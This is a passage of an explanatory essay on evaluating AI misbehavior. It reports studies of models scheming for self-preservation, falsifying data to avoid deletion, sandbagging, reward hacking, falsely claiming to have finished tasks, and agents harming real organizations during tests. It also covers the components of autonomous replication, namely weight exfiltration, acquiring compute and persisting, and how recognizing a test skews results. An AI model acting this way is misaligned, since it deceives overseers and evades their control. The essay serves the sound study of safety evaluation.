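The commenter's argument seems sound if the model expects bad consequences for getting caught. But the review notice had already shown that a prompt can't reliably set a model's beliefs about consequences.

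Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, therefore changed the beliefs by training. They wrote articles, papers and textbook passages describing what a grader rewards, then trained a copy of the model on them. In one set, the grader rewarded a compact way of writing loops in Python, while OpenAI's leadership wanted the ordinary way. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

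grader gap = rate of compact loops when the grader wants them − rate when the leadership wants them

If the first copy writes compact loops 70% of the time and the second 30% (invented numbers), the gap is 40 points in the grader's favor. Setting the grader against another authority matters because the documents also remind the model of compact loops, and it might infer that users want them too. Those effects should be similar in both copies and largely cancel when the two rates are subtracted.

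The gap grew across checkpoints from o3's capability training, while gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed near zero. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit flaws in its grading. That version's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The method gives better evidence of reward-seeking than any prompt can, though its extra training may change more than the intended belief. The results don't settle the argument in the comments, because the researchers' definition of reward-seeking covers both motives.

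The discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* includes a related dispute about whether training produces flexible pursuit of reward or a collection of reflexes that were once rewarded. A reflex should persist even after the reason for it is gone. The post's author accepts that models adapt to what they think a grader wants, but sees much of their everyday misbehavior as reflexive. The toy scenario gives some support to both views. Decoding an obscure program looks flexible, but following the hint after a clear statement that nobody wants it looks more like a habit.

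### When the model has misread the request

Confusion may be a strong explanation in other scenarios, even though it was a weak one in the toy scenario. Gerson and Aditya rebuilt one test in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*. In it, a model reads that if it scores above 50% in arithmetic, it won't be deployed and will lose some of its abilities. DeepSeek-R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, although it could score nearly 100%.

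Gerson and Aditya conclude that the underperformance came entirely from confusion about what the testers wanted, although R1 might appear to have been protecting itself. The prompt also said that the testers wanted to find out whether the model could be deployed. R1 often quoted this, combined it with the rule about high scores, and concluded that the testers wanted a low score. When Gerson and Aditya changed the prompt to make the testers' wishes clearer, the rate of low scores fell from 60.5% to 4.2% for R1 and from 31.6% to 0% for o3.

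That is plausible, but their changes did more than clarify the request. They removed the misleading sentence, lengthened the document and made the consequences less prominent, in one version by moving them into a list of past changes with a note saying models wouldn't see them. A model that cared about deployment might also have stopped underperforming because it paid less attention to the threat. A better control would leave the consequences where they were and add only a sentence asking for the highest possible score. This test would be worth running because Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that the released o3 kept deliberately underperforming through many changes to their version of the scenario.

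### Small changes in realistic settings

In *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues (2026) studied agents in four realistic work settings. Each setting gave the agent a chance to secretly act against the user's wishes in pursuit of a goal such as avoiding its own replacement. The researchers counted an agent as scheming only when it took that action.

Even with the incentives at their strongest, only Gemini 3 Pro falsified data, and it did so in 3 of 100 runs in a single setting, where the honest analysis favored deleting the agent. Zero cases in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so these results rule out common misconduct but not rare misconduct.

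Rates near zero also leave little room to see whether other factors lower them. The researchers therefore added short passages to the agent's instructions that encouraged it to be independent and persistent. A passage written for earlier safety tests raised Gemini's scheming rate in that setting from 3% to 91%. Most passages taken from commercial products had little effect, but one from the Comet web browser raised the rate to 59%. The model was already able to scheme in this setting, so the original 3% measured its propensity to do so.

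They then changed the agent that used the Comet passage.

| Change | Scheming rate |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| Remove the threat of deletion | 3% |
| Make the agent's analysis one input among many | 7% |
| Set all incentives low | 1% |
| Remove the file-editing tool | 7% |
| Remove all tools | 63% |

The first three changes had the effects one would expect of an agent protecting itself. The effects of the tools are harder to explain. The agent cheated slightly more with no tools at all, so the drop in cheating when only the editing tool was removed doesn't show that it had lost the means to cheat. A tool's effect evidently depends on which other tools are present, and other models reacted differently.

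Telling the agent that the user would read the spreadsheet later also raised the scheming rate by up to 25% under some conditions. The model's reasoning suggests that the warning drew its attention to the chance to edit the file first. Hopman and colleagues take this as a sign that such behavior comes more from associations in the prompt than from a consistent strategy. But they ran these tests on one model with one unusual passage, a combination they chose because it schemed often.

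### Twelve factors at once

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, measured such factors across a wider range of scenarios. They ran 23 models in 11 environments, collecting 628,653 samples, and looked for unsanctioned behavior, such as withholding a message that a manager would want to see. Six of their twelve factors were strategic, meaning that a goal-directed agent should care about them. These included a conflict between the agent's goals and the company's, a threat to the agent, and whether misconduct would achieve anything. The other six included general instructions, the date and the amount of irrelevant material.

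They set the factors at random and independently of each other, then fitted a logistic model:

P(unsanctioned behavior) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)))

Here b sets the starting rate for a given model and environment, and each c is the effect of one factor's current setting. Under this formula, changing a factor multiplies the odds of misconduct by the same amount whatever the other factors are. Doubling the odds raises a 5% rate to about 9.5% and a 50% rate to about 67%. The formula has no interaction terms, so it would average over interactions like the tool effects in the Comet example.

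To compare the two groups, the researchers measured how much each improved the model's fit to the data. Write S for the improvement from the strategic factors alone, N for that from the others alone, and T for that from all twelve. The strategic share is

(S − N + T) / 2T

This is the Shapley value again, because it averages the strategic factors' contribution when they are added first (S) and second (T − N). For example, if S is 60, N is 50 and T is 100, the share is 55%. The actual share was slightly over half, with most models between 30% and 70%.

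Järviniemi and colleagues say it is unclear whether half is a lot. The answer also depends on how forcefully they presented each factor. Several paragraphs of company messages might establish a goal conflict, while the signs that misconduct wouldn't work were often subtle. Whether misconduct would work had only a small effect, which counts somewhat against the idea that the models were acting to achieve particular results, unless they missed the signs.

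Even large effects should be checked against the transcripts. Goal conflict had an especially large effect on recent Claude models, mainly in a scenario where a user asks an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase. The models often asked for clarification instead of sending it, as a careful human assistant might, but this counted as unsanctioned behavior.

### When the factor also gives away the test

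Järviniemi and colleagues applied the same statistical model to test recognition in the Claude 4.5 models, which mentioned being in a test most often. Goal conflicts and threats at most doubled the odds that a model would mention a test. Oversight and the chance of success had effects of similar size on these odds but little effect on misconduct. A factor can therefore influence behavior both directly and through test recognition. If models behave better when they suspect a test, a threat that raises suspicion will seem to cause less misconduct than it would in real use.

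Removing the runs in which a model mentions a test doesn't solve this, because a model can recognize a test without saying so, and the remaining runs may differ in other ways. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% from a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. The newer model may have recognized fewer tests or mentioned them less often. *AutoHoney* tries to make tests harder to recognize by placing opportunities for misconduct in real software projects.

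### Choosing scenarios because a model misbehaved

The first versions of the environments in *Propensity Inference* typically produced no misconduct, so Järviniemi and colleagues had to revise them until some appeared. Such revision can create false effects. If someone adjusted a scenario containing a threat until the model misbehaved and then removed the threat, misconduct would drop somewhat even if the threat had no effect, because the adjustments were selected for producing misconduct with the threat present. The researchers reduced this problem by testing each revision on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models.

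Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) used a stronger filter in *SchemeArena*. They generated scenarios in which an agent has a harmless task and, depending on the stage, a long-term goal such as self-preservation. They ran four models on each scenario with the goal and a light hint about pursuing it, and kept the scenario only if at least one model schemed. This left 400 scenarios, on which they tested five models, three of which they had also used for filtering.

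| Stage | Scheming rate |
|---|---|
| No goal, pressure or hint | 22–32% |
| Pressure only | 2–8 points higher |
| Long-term goal only | 74–81% for the four models with stated figures |
| Goal and light hint | 63–99% |
| Goal and detailed hint | 69% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 96% or more for o1 and o4-mini |

The 22–32% in the first row is far above the rates that Hopman and colleagues found, but the figures aren't comparable. The filter removed every scenario in which all four models had behaved well. The definition of scheming is also broader, since it can include suspicious reasoning that the agent never acts on. And because the filter was run with the goal and the hint in place, it favored scenarios where those two components lead to scheming, which probably exaggerates the jump between the first row and the third.

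Some of the scheming in the first row may also be false alarms by the automatic judge. On a sample that people had also labeled, the judge's accuracy and precision were both 83.03%, and it missed no scheming. Those three results can only occur together if the judge flagged every case, including the 17% that people considered harmless. The sample therefore gives no evidence that the judge can recognize harmless behavior.

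### Propensity stages and capability stages

Ruan and colleagues use the stages without hints to measure propensity and those with hints to measure capability. In their experiments, they count the stage with only a long-term goal as a test of propensity, but elsewhere in the paper they count any stage with an explicit goal as a test of capability. This classification matters because their main conclusion is that explicit goals drive the propensity to scheme. An agent instructed to keep itself in operation is partly following instructions when it pursues that goal. The first two rows are a better guide to what the models do without being told to.

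A low score on a capability stage doesn't show that a model lacks the ability, because the score may also reflect propensity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet schemed in 76% of scenarios when given only a goal, but in 63% with a light hint and 69% with a detailed one. The hints can't have made it less able to scheme, but the more explicit requests may have made it refuse more often.

When Ruan and colleagues told the models that somebody was watching their actions but not their reasoning, the scheming rates of o4-mini, o1 and Claude unexpectedly rose by about 5 percentage points each. With 400 scenarios, the standard error of each difference is about 3 points if the runs are independent, so none of the increases is convincing by itself, though all three are in the same direction.

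A harmless task that needs the same skills would give a fairer measure of capability. To test whether the warehouse agent can keep something out of a shared log, the company could ask it to help plan a surprise party. If the agent kept the party out of the log in 95% of runs but concealed a mistake in only 2%, the company would have good reason to think that it can conceal mistakes but seldom tries. If it also failed to keep the party secret, the 2% would be very weak evidence about its honesty.

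## Can tests of components rule out a dangerous capability?

If a model can't do something dangerous, its propensity to try matters much less. Evaluators with evidence of inability could therefore avoid many of the difficulties of measuring propensity. For the most dangerous abilities, they often look for this evidence by testing each ability's components.

One reason is safety. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests leading models, gave agents access to the open internet during a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026). The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. It reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it has since restricted internet access, begun monitoring runs as they happen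 and reassessed how it designs the tests.

The other reason is that the whole task may be so hard that all current models score zero on it. Scores on the parts can then show which models are closer to succeeding.

### Studying scheming in parts

Carlsmith's *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming* discusses scheming, in which a model behaves well in training to help it gain power later. This behavior may be impossible to test as a whole. A capable schemer would also behave well whenever it suspected a test. The most informative test would be a real chance to escape or seize control, which nobody can safely offer.

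He suggests studying three components separately, or in combinations that don't give the model a full set of reasons to deceive its testers. An episode here is the period of activity over which training rewards the model.

| Component | One way to study it |
|---|---|
| Awareness of its own situation | See whether the model can tell apart inputs from different stages of training |
| Goals that extend beyond the episode | Train models on episodes of different lengths and see how far ahead their goals reach |
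| Seeking reward now in order to gain power later | Train a hostile habit into a model and see whether it survives further training |

The last experiment tests only part of its component. A schemer cooperates with training partly to protect its goals, so it matters whether anything like a goal can survive training.

Carlsmith suggests studying long-term goals in models that don't yet know they are in training. Such a model might have the goals but would have no reason to hide them, so its behavior should be easier to trust. But the researcher has to assume pure insertion, which here means that the goals would stay much the same once the model understood its situation.

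He also favors moving gradually toward realism. Researchers might show that a model is capable of a behavior, then produce the behavior artificially, then look for it after ordinary training, and finally look for it after training designed to prevent it. His own suggestions mostly concern the first two steps, which can show that scheming is possible but not how often it would arise. He thinks failed attempts to produce a component will often be informative too.

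### When one necessary part is missing

Suppose the warehouse agent could plan a correct route in only 2% of runs. If it can't fetch goods without a route, it can't fetch them in more than 2% of runs, however well it counts. In general,

P(whole) ≤ the smallest of p₁, p₂, …, pₖ

Every successful run includes a success at every necessary part, so the success rate for the whole task can't be higher than the rate for any necessary part. Unlike the product rule, this limit holds even when the parts aren't independent. If a model can't do one necessary part, it can't do the whole task.

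The limit holds only if a model does no better on a part within the full task than in that part's own test. This is not always true. In An and colleagues' tests, one model solved most word problems but did badly when asked only to extract the numbers.

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the argument from inability in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They argue that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both basic awareness of its situation and the stealth of the most skilled 5% of people, so lacking either would be enough to make it safe. They gave seven models 5 tests of stealth and 11 of awareness, and no model passed more than two of the stealth tests or three of the awareness tests.

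The researchers' safety case holds until a model passes at least four stealth tests and at least nine awareness tests. A model that passed all five stealth tests and eight awareness tests would still count as safe, so the result depends heavily on the exact thresholds, which the researchers acknowledge are somewhat arbitrary.

They also assume that companies will watch AI systems about as closely as their staff, since ordinary oversight has usually stopped all but the most skilled employees from doing serious damage. If a company checked its AI agents' work less carefully than its employees', a model could do harm with less stealth.

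### The parts of autonomous replication

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) applies the argument to autonomous replication, in which an AI system makes copies of itself that can spread across the internet. The institute identified four abilities that replication requires by adapting fault tree analysis, an engineering method that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of causes that could produce it.

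| Ability | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| Obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that define it) | Copy a set of weights from a protected server |
| Obtaining money or computing power | Open an account with a cloud provider |
| Replicating onto other computers | Set up a working copy that can make further copies |
| Persisting there | Build a system for coordinating a network of machines |

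The benchmark has 20 task families and 65 or 86 individual tasks (the institute's announcement gives both figures). The agents worked in a closed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

The institute tested seven models. The best one scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 of the 20 when it faced only the hardest versions. These scores are lenient, because they count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the 50% line corresponds to

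1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5, so p ≈ 6.7%

A lenient score makes sense when one success may be enough to cause harm, but a score below the threshold doesn't show that a model lacks the capability. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts would score 40%, yet it would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

The models were good at tasks with well-defined interfaces, such as buying computing power from a provider's website. They had trouble setting up copies that would keep running, getting past more realistic protections around the weights, and passing an identity check. The institute concludes that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate autonomously, but it doesn't claim that a model that can do them all would succeed.

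The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later results for 11 of the 20 families. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

An average like this shows fast progress, but the argument from inability depends on the model's weakest ability. Suppose one model scores 95%, 95%, 45% and 5% on the four abilities, and another scores 60% on each. Both average 60%, but the first can replicate at most 5% of the time, while the second might do so up to 60% of the time. The actual models were also uneven, doing best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at replicating onto other computers and persisting there.

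The institute thought these models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real-world conditions. They would have to complete several actions in sequence without anyone noticing, and the benchmark tasks are simpler than the real ones.

### Is the part necessary, and did the model do its best?

An agent that can't read a map may still find the right shelf by visiting every shelf in the warehouse, because reading the map is only one way to find it. In a fault tree, an event that needs several things together can't happen if any one of them is missing. But if there are several ways to do one of those things, every way has to fail, so ruling out the event this way requires a complete list of them.

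Every model failed the identity check in RepliBench, for example, and the institute inferred that models would face serious barriers to using traditional financial services without human help. That inference is sensible, but it doesn't show that the models couldn't obtain resources, because a person might help them and the same models handled cryptocurrency payments well. The institute also expected later models to do much better at the check, because the relevant technology had improved since the tests.

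A failed test is also weak evidence of inability if the model wasn't trying. In RepliBench, some models took no action but claimed to have finished the task. Others noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue, skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious, or stopped early despite instructions not to. All of these count as failures, but they reflect propensity at least as much as capability.

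A model might deliberately underperform to hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Security Institute found that models can sandbag when told to, but it hadn't detected any doing so unprompted. This is only partly reassuring, because its detection methods became less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task. Carlsmith is more optimistic about cases where people know what action would demonstrate the ability.

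Even a model that is trying may need better tools or prompts. When the institute spent two weeks improving the harness for one leading model, its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42% of 200 failed runs by agents that test computer security were due to gaps in tools or knowledge that engineers could fill. Phuong and colleagues looked for the best prompts only for Google's own Gemini models and reused them for other companies' models, so they have less confidence in those results.

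A safety case can be stronger if tests find that the model lacks two necessary components instead of one. If each finding has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But a poor harness or a general reluctance to do the tasks could cause both failures. In the worst case the errors always occur together, and the chance that both are wrong is still 10%, the same as for one finding.

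### When a model passes every part

Once a model passes all the component tests, evaluators can no longer use the argument from inability. They still don't know whether it can do the whole task, because skills that work separately can fail in combination, and small error rates add up over a long task. Deng and colleagues attributed the other 58% of the agents' failures to problems that persisted even with adequate tools and knowledge. The agents often completed individual stages but lost information between them, or committed too early to an approach that failed.

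The AI Security Institute's cyber tests allow a comparison between separate skills and a longer task. Each narrow test covers one skill. The cyber ranges are simulated computer networks in which an agent has to complete a long chain of steps. The first simulates a company's network and has 32 steps.

In the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest narrow tasks every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and the sixth when the testers removed a token limit. But Mythos Preview finished the range in only 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

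Small error rates at each step could explain the gap, even if combining skills adds no difficulty. A model with 97% accuracy per step would finish all 32 steps in only 38% of runs. However, the narrow tasks aren't the same as the steps in the range, so their scores can't be used to calculate the expected completion rate.

### Partial progress through 32 steps

Counting completed steps gives more information than recording only success or failure.

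| Model | Token limit | Average steps | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

The results with the smaller limit come from *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, and the others from the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range.

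If the institute had recorded only completed runs, GPT-4o and Opus 4.6 would have looked the same. The steps also show that Opus 4.6 got much further with a larger token limit, so its results with 10 million tokens are weak evidence of what it can't do. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no point at which additional tokens stopped helping.

But an average number of steps can't show how close a model is to finishing. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps, so its seven other runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. The main difference between the two models was that Mythos Preview sometimes finished.

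The steps are also unequal. Before Mythos Preview, the best run had completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. The researchers estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole range, or 43%. The ten missing steps would therefore take an average of 48 minutes each, about three times as long as the others. (The April results put the whole range at 20 hours, so these estimates are rough.)

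Ten runs are also too few to show that a model can't finish. The result for Opus 4.6 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

Even a correct finding that a model can't do something may soon be out of date. In April, Mythos Preview couldn't complete the institute's second range, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The institute warned that this didn't necessarily show a weakness with industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network leading to them. By May, a newer version of the same model had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

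### The harder range

In December, the institute published results for a harder range called Zero Energy. It has stronger security than the 32-step range and, unlike that range, no route that the designers deliberately left open. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that reached the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

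The AI Security Institute described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That seems right for this setting, but the models might do worse against a real company. The simulated network had no human defense team, and the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the testers had disabled the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that a setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the researchers intended. However, the lack of internet access may have made the task harder.

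These differences affect which components the range can test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that, in separate tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% for avoiding detection and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Yet only GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy. Avoiding detection may have mattered little there because nobody was defending the network, but it could be essential in a real attack. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

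### Deciding without proof

Companies have to decide how to handle a model before all of this is resolved. OpenAI classifies a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. To rule out that level, OpenAI would have to show that the model can do neither.

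In August 2026, OpenAI announced that the upcoming Astra model had performed well enough in preliminary tests that the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level. This is a weaker claim than saying the model had reached that level. But a company that added precautions only after someone had demonstrated the whole capability would have none during the period when tests could no longer show that the model was safe.

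It is also risky to assume that the next model will lack the same ability. Phuong and colleagues apply their safety case to the models they tested and those models' immediate successors. They have some margin for this, because the tested models were well below both thresholds. But GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed. When a safety case depends on a model lacking one component, the company should retest that component for every new version of the model, and whenever users get a better harness or a much larger token limit.
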